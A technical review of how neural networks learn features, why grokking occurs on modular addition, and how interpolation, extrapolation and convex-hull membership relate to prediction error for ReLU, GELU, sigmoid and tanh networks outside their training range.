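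There are 161,700 ways to choose k = 3 inputs out of d = 100, and 24 examples are enough to make it more than 99% likely that only the right choice fits. The difficulty is finding that choice without trying all of them. A kernel method needs on the order of dᵏ examples, as it does for polynomials.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, analysed what a one-hidden-layer network needs. They consider gradient descent with noisy gradients, whose precision depends on the number of examples. Roughly, training fails unless

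(weights × steps × examples) / (chance of success)

exceeds half the number of possible choices. For 3 inputs out of 100 this is only about 81,000, which a modest network easily exceeds. For 10 out of 1,000 it is about 10²³, although fewer than a hundred examples would determine the answer. The formula also shows that a larger network or longer training can make up for a shortage of data, at least as far as this bound is concerned.

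They proved that varying s, the number of non-zero weights each hidden unit starts with, makes such a trade possible. When s is larger than k, a network with about (d/s)ᵏ hidden units can find the relevant inputs from about d²(s/k)ᵏ⁻¹ examples. For k = 3, cutting s to a third means the network needs a ninth as many examples but 27 times as many units.

Each extra unit is another chance to start with connections to all the relevant inputs. A unit that starts with connections to only ten of 100 inputs has a chance of about one in 1,350 of including all three relevant ones, so a network with several thousand such units will probably contain a few that do. Those units have only seven irrelevant inputs to rule out, so they can learn which inputs matter from less data. In the kernel regime, by contrast, extra width does not help the network select inputs.

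Edelman and colleagues found the same trade-off between width and data in experiments with 100 inputs and k = 3. They trained each combination of network width and dataset size 50 times, and wider networks succeeded with smaller datasets. They also tested wide networks with sparse starting weights on 16 classification tasks using real tabular data. These networks did better than ordinary ones and sometimes beat tuned random forests, a standard method for such data.

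### When extra inputs are copies

In the parity problem, each additional input is irrelevant to the label. Real measurements are often redundant, like neighbouring pixels or genes that switch on together. Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, model this redundancy with N hidden signs, each with its own cluster of inputs. Every input equals its cluster's hidden sign times a random noise factor, and the label can be any function of the N signs.

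If each input differs from its hidden sign 20% of the time and there are 100 inputs per cluster, a majority vote within the cluster is wrong less than once in a billion cases. More inputs make the hidden signs clearer, so the required number of examples should not need to grow with d. Cornacchia and Massoulié proved that for a fixed N it grows at most as a power of log d.

This holds if the total signal grows in proportion to d and no cluster's share of it becomes negligible. The proof also assumes a particular kind of activation function and a simplified training procedure that updates the hidden weights only once. The number of hidden units is proportional to 2ᴺ, so the result is useful only when there are few clusters. If the signal is much weaker, the number of examples needed for the guarantee again grows as a power of d, even in the simplest version of the model.

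Ordinary training behaved similarly in the experiments, which used a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units to learn the product of three hidden signs, with 20% of the inputs flipped. Once d was large enough, the number of examples needed stayed nearly constant.

They also trained a network to recognise three types of blood cell from gene activity. Using more than 200 genes hardly changed the accuracy for a given number of examples. This is weaker evidence, because the cell types were already well separated in the data, and the first 200 genes were the most variable, so adding more probably mattered less anyway.

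### Features that appear at a threshold

A target may also have many directions of unequal importance. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) consider a one-hidden-layer teacher whose number of hidden units is proportional to d. Each hidden unit is a feature, and the size of its output weight, vᵢ, determines its importance. The student's predictions are the best possible given the data and everything about the teacher except its hidden weights.

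Feature i becomes learnable when

(n/d) · vᵢ² / (Δ + ε) > λ,

where Δ is the variance of the label noise, ε is the student's current error and λ is a constant that depends on the activation function. Below the threshold, the student's overlap with the feature is essentially zero. Above it, the overlap jumps to a positive value. The features that the student hasn't learned act as extra noise, which is why ε appears next to Δ.

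Suppose the output weights fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The tenth feature then needs up to 100 times as much data as the first, and four times as much data roughly doubles the number of learnable features. The error falls in many small steps that together follow 1/√n. Once the network has learned all the features, more data only refines them, and the error falls as 1/n. With 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, this change comes at around two million examples, ignoring constants.

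Each jump resembles the one in the ±1 perceptron, but the overlap stays below 1, so the error doesn't drop to zero. The jumps depend on the activation function. Nguyen and Barbier's theory covers functions without a quadratic component, such as tanh. In a simpler model with one feature, they find that ReLU has no such threshold.

The derivation is heuristic. Simulations agreed with the predicted errors and overlaps, but they started with the learnable features already in place, so they did not test how many features are learnable. Networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, provide a more independent check. With 40,000 examples, a student with fewer hidden units than the teacher's 100 predicted better than a student with 100, as expected if the extra units can only fit noise.

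Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) connect such transitions to the kernel regime in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*. In their theory, an infinitely wide network reduces to kernel ridge regression, while a finite one can abruptly align with the target. Their basic equations predict roughly when this alignment happens but underestimate how much it improves generalisation. The theory matched their experiments only after they added a feedback effect, in which the network relies increasingly on inputs that have already proved useful.

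### Grokking and the addition table

A network sometimes fits its training data long before it predicts new cases well, a delay known as grokking. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts a run as grokking if test accuracy first exceeds 95% at least 500 passes through the data after training accuracy reaches 100%.

Montanari and Wang found that, for a single hidden unit, the delay depends on the amount of data. With 5,000 inputs and 17.5 examples per input, the unit's training error fell early while its overlap with the target direction stayed near zero. The overlap rose only later, and the test error then fell. The delay grows as the number of examples per input falls towards 6.0, below which the unit doesn't find the direction. In their explanation, gradient descent first follows the steep slopes of the training loss, and follows a gentler downward curve towards the target only when these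 flatten out. They proved that this curve appears at a threshold, but they support its link to the later course of training with only a heuristic argument and simulations.

The standard test case for grokking is modular addition. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) lists about a dozen earlier papers on grokking in modular arithmetic, including work by Gromov (2023) and by Mohamadi and colleagues (2024). The task is to find the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 97, for example, 96 + 5 gives 4. The possible questions form a table with 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells, and the network trains on some cells and has to fill in the rest. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), as in many such studies, each number has its own input for each of the two positions, which is 1 if the number is present and 0 otherwise, making 194 inputs for p = 97.

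With fixed features, kernel regression does worse than random guessing on this task. A typical kernel treats two cells as similar only if they share a row or a column, so kernel regression gives higher scores to answers that appear in the same row or column of the training data. But every answer occurs exactly once in each row and each column, so the right answer for an empty cell has not yet appeared in either. Even if only one cell of the table is missing, the right answer gets the lowest score of the 97 possible answers.

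Trained hidden units can instead represent each number as an angle, 2πfa/p for some whole number f. Adding angles automatically wraps around after a full circle, just as modular addition does. The network can then score each possible answer c by

cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p),

which is largest when c is the right remainder. Combining several values of f makes the best answer stand out more clearly. Such periodic units are called Fourier features, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how they develop in a one-hidden-layer network. Because the same angles apply throughout the table, each training cell helps with cells in other rows and columns.

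How much of the table the network needs depends on the setup. With separate inputs for each number in each position, the network can't learn anything about a number in a position where it never appears during training. If the training set is a random 5% of the cells for p = 97, about one of the 194 inputs is typically missing, so perfect accuracy usually requires a larger fraction. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 20% of the table, or 1,882 cells, and reports that the delay disappears with larger fractions. However, *Grokking Can Be Steered* studies the delay with 60% of a smaller table, for p = 31, in a network with two hidden layers.

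The task is also slightly easier for some of the networks than the 20% figure suggests. The study's fully connected networks add the codes of the two numbers before processing them, so 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 are the same input. About a fifth of the test cells are training cells with the numbers swapped, so these networks have already been trained on those inputs. A network with separate inputs for the two positions has to learn that the order doesn't matter.

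Filling in the table tests generalisation but not extrapolation, because the training cells are a random sample of the whole table. A network trained for p = 97 has no input for the number 200. Adding one would not help, because its weights would be untrained.

The training cells may not determine whether the network should extrapolate using ordinary addition or addition modulo 97. If both numbers are always below 49, their sum is at most 96, so the two operations give the same answer in every cell. A network could fill in all of that part of the table correctly without any evidence about whether 60 + 60 should be 120 or 23.

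## When is a new prediction an interpolation and when an extrapolation?

Questions outside the training data are easy to identify for an addition table, because a number is either in the table or not. This is harder for a photograph with thousands of pixel values. Under the usual geometric test, a prediction is an interpolation if the new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, and an extrapolation otherwise. By this test, nearly every new image that a classifier handles requires extrapolation, even if it comes from the same source as the training images.

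### The convex hull

The convex hull contains every weighted average of the training inputs, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. With one input variable, it is the segment from the smallest training value to the largest. For the five points between −0.8 and 0.8, a prediction at x = 0.5 is therefore an interpolation and one at x = 0.9 an extrapolation. With two variables, the hull is the polygon that a rubber band would form if stretched around the points. If the training inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hull is a triangle. It contains (0.3, 0.3) but not (0.7, 0.7), even though 0.7 is within the training range of each variable.

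When the rule is a straight line, the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation matters because errors in the labels can grow beyond it. For the line through the two outermost of the five points, at x = −0.8 and x = 0.8, the prediction at x = 0.5 is an average of their labels with weights of about 0.19 and 0.81. At x = 10 the weights still add up to 1, but they are −5.75 and 6.75, so an error in the label at x = 0.8 becomes almost seven times as large in the prediction.

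Some points cannot be reached even with negative weights. For example, if all the training inputs lie on one line in the plane, no such combination of them gives a point off the line. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls a prediction at an unreachable point a hyperpolation, and keeps "extrapolation" for predictions at points outside the hull that negative weights can reach.

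A point is outside the hull exactly when a flat boundary can separate it from all the training inputs, so Cover's count applies here too. Suppose the training distribution is symmetric about its centre. The centre is outside the hull if some flat boundary through it has all the training inputs on one side. Reflecting an input through the centre has the same effect as reversing its label, so the chance that the centre is outside the hull equals a perceptron's chance of fitting coin-toss labels. That chance drops sharply beyond two examples per input dimension.

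The hull therefore soon contains the centre, but in high dimensions hardly any inputs are near the centre. If points are spread evenly through a ball in 100 dimensions, only about one in 38,000 lies less than 90% of the way from the centre to the surface.

### Why new points nearly always fall outside

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that new inputs with more than about 100 dimensions almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training examples. They state a theorem for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point is almost certainly outside the hull if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d examples, and almost certainly inside if there are more. For d = 100, the threshold is about 10¹³ examples.

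This threshold is much too low because the cited theorem is about a different event, that none of the sampled points lies inside the hull of the others. Each of the n points has its own chance of falling inside, so at least one does so at a much smaller n than a typical new point would.

*On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (Sidorov, 2018) uses a bound that clarifies the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The convex hull of n points sampled from a d-dimensional ball covers at most n/2ᵈ of the ball's volume. Each sampled point p defines a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the large ball's centre to p. The smaller ball's radius is at most half that of the large ball, so its volume is at most 1/2ᵈ as large. The n smaller balls together cover the hull. With the centre as the origin, any point z in the hull is a weighted average of the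 sampled points, so z·z is the same weighted average of the values z·p. At least one p therefore satisfies z·p ≥ z·z, which is the condition for z to lie in that p's smaller ball.

With 10¹³ examples in 100 dimensions, a new point therefore has less than a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of being inside. The real threshold for a ball is roughly d^(d/2), or 10¹⁰⁰ examples, according to a theorem by Pivovarov quoted in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020). For a cube it is about 2.14ᵈ, or 10³³, so correcting the theorem strengthens the argument. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds at least exponential growth for other distributions too, including some with heavy tails.

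Real images are much more regular than random points, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large set of photographs). They cut patches of increasing size from the centre of each image. The share of test patches inside the hull of the training patches fell exponentially with the number of dimensions and became negligible well before the patches reached full size.

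The features computed by a trained image network gave similar results. With 10 of the network's 512 features, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour inside the convex hull of the training data hardly affects its accuracy on new data, because new data hardly ever fall there. Their argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that networks can predict well anywhere. Testing whether an input lies outside the hull classes nearly every new input as extrapolation, so it can't separate good predictions from bad ones, and they call for a better geometric definition.

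### The answer depends on the coordinates

Suppose every input lies on a circle of radius 1 and the training set is 1,000 evenly spaced points on that circle. Their convex hull is a polygon with 1,000 corners. Any new point on the circle is outside the polygon, but by less than 0.000005. If we describe each input by its angle instead, almost every new input lies between two training inputs.

Balestriero and colleagues simulated data of this kind, with inputs on a curve that bent through many dimensions, so that a single number gave each input's position. The number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve passed through. They took this as evidence that low-dimensional structure does not help, but it could equally be a reason to look for better coordinates.

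Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, examined networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed the outputs of these units into a few numbers and then reconstructed them. Eight numbers, or even four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in these coordinates nearly all the test images were inside the training hull.

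This result is partly due to the small number of coordinates, because in four dimensions few new points fall outside the hull of tens of thousands of training points. The autoencoder would also reduce a picture of a shoe to four numbers, and the resulting point could easily fall inside the hull of the digits.

With 16 numbers, only about half of the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare how well hull membership and distance to the nearest training image predicted accuracy. Distance was the better predictor. The networks were more likely to be wrong about images far from the training data, even inside the hull, while the effect of hull membership varied between networks and datasets.

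Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured how far test images lie from the convex hull of the training set. In pixel space, every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image is outside the hull. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image is about 3,500 units away, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter, while two training images are on average 4,838 units apart. Shuffling the pixels makes the distances to the hull orders of magnitude larger, so the real images are comparatively close to it.

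Yousefzadeh therefore separates moderate extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the training data, from extrapolation beyond that scope. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles extrapolates beyond that scope when it confidently classifies a handwritten digit as a cat.

Yousefzadeh also found that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull in a 64-dimensional layer of a trained network, and saw no sign of a simpler space in which the images would lie inside it. This need not contradict Bonnasse-Gahot's finding, because the autoencoder used there can straighten curves, much as the angle does for the circle. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both are probably right.

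The hull test is more informative when the data have fewer dimensions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) compared predictions inside and outside the hull on 109 classification datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect, random forests scored 0.88 inside and 0.82 outside, and logistic regression scored 0.82 and 0.78. The gap does not show that the boundary itself matters, because points outside the hull also tend to be farther from the data. Barbiero and colleagues note that a point just outside the hull but close to known examples can be easier to predict than one in a sparse region inside it.

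### Outside the support, or far from the data

The support of the training distribution doesn't depend on the sample or on the choice of coordinates. But the support of a normal distribution includes every number, so 10 is within the support of a standard normal even though a thousand draws will practically never include a value that large. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) defines extrapolation by the support and adds a second definition relative to the sample.

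Distance from the training data is a matter of degree, and errors often grow with it. In one example from *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025), a model's errors grew as the training data became sparser and as inputs moved away from the centre of that data.

Raw distances, however, are much less informative in high dimensions. With 100 independent normal inputs and a million training examples, the example nearest to a new point is typically about 10 units away, while a random one is about 14 away. Pixel distances are also a poor guide because moving a cat to the other side of a picture changes many pixels but not the right label.

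Mahalanobis distance corrects for how much the data vary in each direction. Suppose two inputs each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 14.1. The second point is unusual because the two inputs rarely have opposite signs.

Whether a test set counts as far from the training data still depends on the choice of features. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance to check whether its models failed because the test ships were too different from the training ships. One of its measures is the share of test cases farther out than 95% of the training cases. The study tries three sets of features for the same ships, and the result depends on which set it uses.

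### Directions that training never covered

A network's own training provides another way to measure similarity. When gradient descent corrects the error on a training example xₙ, it moves the weights along the gradient ∇f(xₙ), the direction in which the output for xₙ changes fastest. This also changes the output for any other input x, in proportion to

K(x, xₙ) = ∇f(x)·∇f(xₙ).

The final prediction at x is its starting value plus all these changes. Pedro Domingos derived this formula in 2020 and called the similarity accumulated over training the path kernel. If the gradient at x stays perpendicular to all the training gradients, training never changes the prediction at x.

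*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to training methods that use random batches of examples, including Adam. It gives the example of a one-hidden-layer network that learns y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each of the network's six ReLU units is zero until x passes a threshold. If one threshold starts at 2, no training input activates that unit, so its weights never change. Above x = 2, the unit adds an untrained slope to the prediction. Guo and colleagues detect this by counting the independent gradient directions in the training set, then counting again with the test inputs included. If the number rises, the test inputs have gradient directions that the training set did not cover.

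For a linear unit, the gradient is the input x with a 1 appended for the bias, so the uncovered inputs are exactly those that count as hyperpolation. In the five-point example, x = 10 is covered, so the data determine the fitted line's prediction there, but not whether the true rule is a straight line.

In a larger test, Guo and colleagues trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and compared its gradients for all ten digits. On a two-dimensional map of the gradients, the trained digits formed separate clusters, while the digits 5 to 9 overlapped with one another. This is weak evidence, because such maps can be misleading. Balestriero and colleagues used eight similar methods to map the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but none of the maps preserved this.

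Two other experiments compared gradients directly, using networks trained on all ten handwritten digits. One network recognised printed versions of 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well, but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy tended to be higher where the gradients for printed and handwritten digits were similar. The gradients for the letters M, N, U, V and A had low similarity to those for every digit. Each character had only about ten images, so these results are suggestive at best. The proofs require smooth activation functions, so they don't strictly cover ReLU networks like these.

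### Which definition suits which question

The important distinction for average accuracy is whether new inputs come from the training distribution. If they do, the VC guarantees and held-out test sets remain valid even if every new input is outside the convex hull of the training inputs. Statistical tests can sometimes detect when a batch of inputs comes from a different distribution.

Distance in the network's learned features is more useful for deciding whether a single prediction needs checking than whether the input lies inside the convex hull of the training data, because distance can rank inputs that all lie outside the hull. Gradient directions can show that training left part of a prediction at its random starting value.

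When software searches a learned model for the best design, limiting the search to the hull helps keep it from choosing an input far from the training data, where the model may overestimate how good the design is. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces this use of the hull for neural networks to 1994. It also describes an enlarged hull, because the ordinary one may be too restrictive when there are many input variables.

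Whether a point lies inside the hull does not determine whether its prediction can be trusted, because the hull contains no information about the rule. A curve can fit all five training points and still be far off at x = 0.5, well inside their hull. Distance in learned features can also mislead, since a network that relies on the background would place a cow on sand close to many pictures of camels. A prediction far from the data can still be right, for example when a student network has recovered its teacher's weights and the teacher's rule still applies there. Adcock and colleagues prove that even without exact recovery, the error outside the training range can keep falling as the sample grows, if the function is sufficiently smooth.

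## What does a shallow network predict outside the range of its data?

A network's error far from its data depends on how it continues the function it has learned. In a network with one hidden layer, the activation function largely determines the shape of this continuation. For example, a ReLU network's predictions always eventually follow a straight line, even if the true rule keeps curving.

### Straight lines past the last breakpoint

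A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a threshold and follows a straight line on the other. For example, max(0, 2x − 4) is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 2. The network's output is a weighted sum of such units plus a constant, so it is made of straight pieces that meet at the thresholds, which are called breakpoints. A network with one input and m hidden units has at most m breakpoints.

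To the right of the last breakpoint, no unit switches on or off, so the slope is constant. The active units there are the ones with positive input weights, and the slope is the sum of each unit's input weight times its output weight. To the left of the first breakpoint, the units with negative input weights determine the slope in the same way.

Suppose a network has learned x² almost perfectly from examples between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so if the network continues along the tangent beyond that point, it predicts 6x − 9, and its error is (x − 3)².

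| x | True value, x² | Tangent, 6x − 9 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.60 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 51 | 49 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 1,191 | 38,809 |

Predictions just outside the range are still accurate. If an application can tolerate an error of 0.1, the tangent is usable up to about x = 3.3.

With several inputs, the output also follows a straight line far enough along any ray from the origin, because the ray crosses only a finite number of breakpoints. The line's slope depends on the ray's direction. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved this for ReLU networks of any depth in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*.

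### More data improves only the fit inside the range

In *Exactness at Inference*, Marinho Rocha and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 12 hidden units to fit x², using 5, 10, 25 or 150 evenly spaced examples between −3 and 3. With more examples, the error inside this range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of usable breakpoints, where the slope changed by more than 0.05, rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement therefore came from better-placed breakpoints.

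The number of breakpoints still limits the accuracy. Twelve breakpoints divide the range into 13 pieces, and a straight piece of width h differs from x² by at least h²/8 somewhere. The largest error therefore can't fall below about 0.027, however many examples there are. Trained networks usually have larger errors than this kind of limit. In a related experiment with 24 networks of various widths, Marinho Rocha and colleagues found largest errors between 1.3 and 14.9 times the minimum possible.

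Adding data or units does little to improve the prediction at x = 6. The best fit with 13 pieces has a final slope of about 5.54, so it predicts about 25.6 there. As the pieces get shorter, the final slope approaches 6 and the prediction approaches 27. The network can become arbitrarily accurate between −3 and 3 while its error at x = 6 stays at about 9. A breakpoint outside this range could change the prediction, but the examples don't determine where it should be.

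### How soon the straight line begins

Two papers from 1992 reported that networks extrapolated poorly even on simple polynomials. In one of them, *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, Barnard and Wessels discussed earlier reports of anomalous behaviour in a diagnosis application. They attributed it to a mismatch between the application and the technique rather than to a deficiency in the network itself.

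A network has finitely many breakpoints, so its output eventually becomes a straight line, though possibly very far from the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) calculated how quickly this happens for an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with squared error in the kernel regime. Beyond a distance t from the origin in a given direction, the slope differs from its final value by at most an amount of order 1/t, so going ten times as far reduces this bound to about a tenth. The constant depends on the direction and the training data.

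Xu and colleagues also tested networks of ordinary size, using more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded its predictions from the edge of the training region outwards, and fitted a straight line to them. In more than 96% of cases the line explained over 99% of the variance, so the predictions were nearly linear almost as soon as they left the training region. A line fitted to x² over a similar stretch would explain roughly 95%, so the test can distinguish a straight line from a parabola, though it could miss a slight curve.

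As expected, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They had 20,000 training examples with at most eight inputs, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the failure. They could extrapolate the sum of absolute values, |x₁| + |x₂| + …, which has bends but is a straight line along every ray from the origin, but only with suitable training settings. With eight inputs, this function has a different set of slopes for each of the 256 combinations of input signs, so the network has more to learn than it would for a single linear function.

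### Even a linear target needs data in every direction

A linear unit can learn a noiseless linear rule from d examples, but a ReLU network needs more because its output can bend where there is no training data. For example, when an infinitely wide network in the kernel regime, with one input and no biases, is trained on a single example of the rule y = 2x at x = 1, training changes only the units with positive input weights, because the others are inactive there. Only those other units are active at x = −1, so the prediction there, averaged over random initialisations, is 0 instead of −2.

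A second example at x = −1 solves the problem. For any weighted sum z,

max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z,

so the bends of opposite units cancel and leave a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved that the same works with d inputs. If the training set contains d perpendicular inputs and their negatives, 2d examples in all, the network learns a linear rule exactly and predicts correctly at any distance. For 100 inputs, that is 200 examples.

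Real examples are rarely arranged this neatly, so Xu and colleagues also proved a result for random examples. If the support of the training distribution contains a connected region that meets every ray from the origin, the network's predictions converge to the linear rule everywhere as the number of examples grows. A cube around the origin is one such region. The theorem doesn't give the number of examples needed for a particular accuracy.

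Their experiments with 10,000 examples and up to 32 inputs agreed with the theorem. The extrapolation error was small when the data covered all directions, and much larger when one input never varied or when some inputs were always positive or always negative. Many real measurements, such as weight and price, are always positive. Subtracting the average from each input and from the labels centres the data on the origin, but it doesn't add missing combinations, such as a camel on grass when every camel in the data stands on sand.

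### How other activation functions fail

Marinho Rocha and colleagues also compared ReLU with two other activation functions. They trained three networks, each with 64 hidden units, on x² between −3 and 3. All three fitted the data almost exactly. Outside that range, the ReLU network's predictions continued roughly along the tangent.

The second network used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function like tanh. Its output levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both plateaus are above 9, the value at the edge of the data, because many units had not yet reached their flat parts there and the output kept rising for a while. The plateaus differ because different units are active at each end. *Exactness at Inference* describes this as a gentler failure than ReLU's. The output does grow less, but its error is larger. At x = 200, a prediction of about 20 is farther from the correct 40,000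 than the tangent's 1,191.

The third network used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that is common in language models. A single GELU unit grows on one side and approaches zero on the other, but the network's output grew on both sides because 34 of its hidden units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The first group gave the output a slope of 5.50 on the far right, and the second gave it a slope of −5.93 on the far left. The network predicted about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200. Of 15 GELU networks with between 4 and 128 units, 14 had outputs that grew on both sides. The exception fitted the data poorly and had only positive input weights, so its output levelled off on the left.

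The GELU network was the closest of the three to x² between −6 and 6. Two lines with opposite slopes resemble a parabola over a short distance, so a test just outside the training range can make a network look better at extrapolating than it is.

Ziyin and colleagues proved that the output of a tanh network approaches a constant along every ray, however many layers the network has. No ReLU or tanh network can therefore continue a sine wave forever. In their experiments with 512 hidden units, ReLU networks continued in straight lines and tanh networks levelled off.

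### Two conditions for success, and a third

According to *Exactness at Inference*, a network extrapolates correctly only if it can represent the target exactly (representability) and the data rule out every other function it can represent (observability). For a ReLU network, the target must therefore consist of straight pieces, and the training range must contain every bend.

The function |x| can satisfy both conditions. It equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so two ReLU units can represent it, and its only bend is at x = 0. A ReLU network trained on a range that includes 0 extrapolates it with almost no error. If the examples all lay between 1 and 3, they would fit the line y = x just as well, so the network couldn't learn about the bend from them.

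A sawtooth with fifty teeth consists of straight pieces, so a ReLU network with about a hundred units can represent it. But if the training data cover only three of the teeth, the network doesn't predict the other 47. The function x² is curved, so no finite ReLU network can represent it exactly, and no amount of data from a limited range would be enough to extrapolate it correctly.

The two conditions explain why the same kind of network succeeds on |x| and fails on x². They are strict because they concern exact predictions at any distance. They need not hold for an application that needs only moderate accuracy slightly outside the range, as the error of 0.01 at x = 3.1 shows.

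Changing the activation function changes which targets a network can represent. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the target. Networks with the activation z² extrapolated quadratic functions when they had one hidden layer, but not when they had three. Repeated squaring in the deeper networks produces polynomials of up to the eighth degree, many of which fit the data about equally well. Tanh networks extrapolated tanh targets only when the training range was wide enough. Polynomial networks, which multiply features together, remain polynomials of limited degree outside the training range, according to the survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025).

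Ziyin and colleagues proposed an activation function called Snake for repeating patterns. It is defined as x + sin²(ax)/a, where a sets the frequency. They proved that a wide enough network with one hidden layer of Snake units can approximate any continuous periodic function along the whole number line. In an experiment with a = 10, such a network continued a sine wave at the right frequency, but the wave's height was slightly off.

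Training must also find the right function, which is in effect a third condition. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), Snake networks often drifted to very high frequencies and missed the correct solution. With a trainable frequency, they failed to learn even the Snake function itself, which a single unit can represent.

Another approach is to do the nonlinear part of the calculation outside the trained layers, so that they have only a nearly linear step to learn. Xu and colleagues tried this on a network that predicts how stars move under gravity. When they supplied the stars' masses and positions, it extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. It did better when they also supplied each star's gravitational pull on the others, calculated from those masses and positions. Similarly, networks that find the shortest path through a graph extrapolated better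 when the architecture took minimums instead of sums. In both cases the researchers already knew the form of the rule. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out that data from a limited range can't supply that knowledge.

### Drifting towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the predictions of deep image and text networks tend to approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. With squared error, that prediction is the average training label, and for a classifier it is the share of each class in the training data.

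They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions, such as sketches instead of photographs, or skin images from patients in other countries. To measure each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant. The evidence from the product-review dataset is weaker, because they kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, and a network's predictions may well be less confident on inputs it misclassifies, even without a shift.

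One proposed explanation is that the weights respond mainly to the patterns of features that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which alone produce roughly the best constant prediction.

Predictions did not always move towards the constant. Images altered to make a digit classifier fail produced stronger signals than ordinary digits, and its predictions moved away from the constant. The predictions of a network that estimated people's ages from photographs moved towards the constant when the images were blurred, but not when they contained speckled noise. It estimated higher ages for the noisy images, perhaps because their rough texture resembled wrinkles.

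A drift towards a constant output can be useful if that output is a safe choice. Kang and colleagues considered a task with ten classes in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. Always choosing the same class earns −3.5 points on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became noisier, whereas an ordinary classifier cannot abstain and has to guess.

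### Which pattern applies when

Marinho Rocha and colleagues limit their account of growing errors to networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. They expect the drift towards a constant when the outputs are bounded, the network has normalisation layers, or the inputs have many dimensions. Bounded outputs and normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues also observed the drift in networks trained with squared error, whose outputs are unbounded, and the signals shrank in much the same way with and without normalisation.

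The size of the inputs matters more. A noisy photograph is unfamiliar, but its pixel values are in the same range as any other photograph's, whereas the input x = 200 is much larger than anything in the training data. Kang and colleagues assume in their theory that inputs have a limited size. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles the output, so a large enough input can outweigh any shrinking of the signal.

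Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) reconcile the two patterns similarly in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. In many dimensions, most pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the kernel of a very wide ReLU network gives a new input of moderate size about the same similarity to every training example. The network therefore makes nearly the same prediction for different unfamiliar inputs. If the inputs grow without limit, the similarities generally grow too, and the predictions can also grow.

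A single normalisation layer can prevent this growth. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's values from each value and divides the result by their standard deviation, so making the input ten times larger hardly changes the output. Ziomek and colleagues proved that one such layer keeps the average prediction of an infinitely wide trained network bounded, however far the input is from the data. The guarantee depends on how gradient descent trains the network, because other weights could fit the data equally well and still give unbounded outputs.

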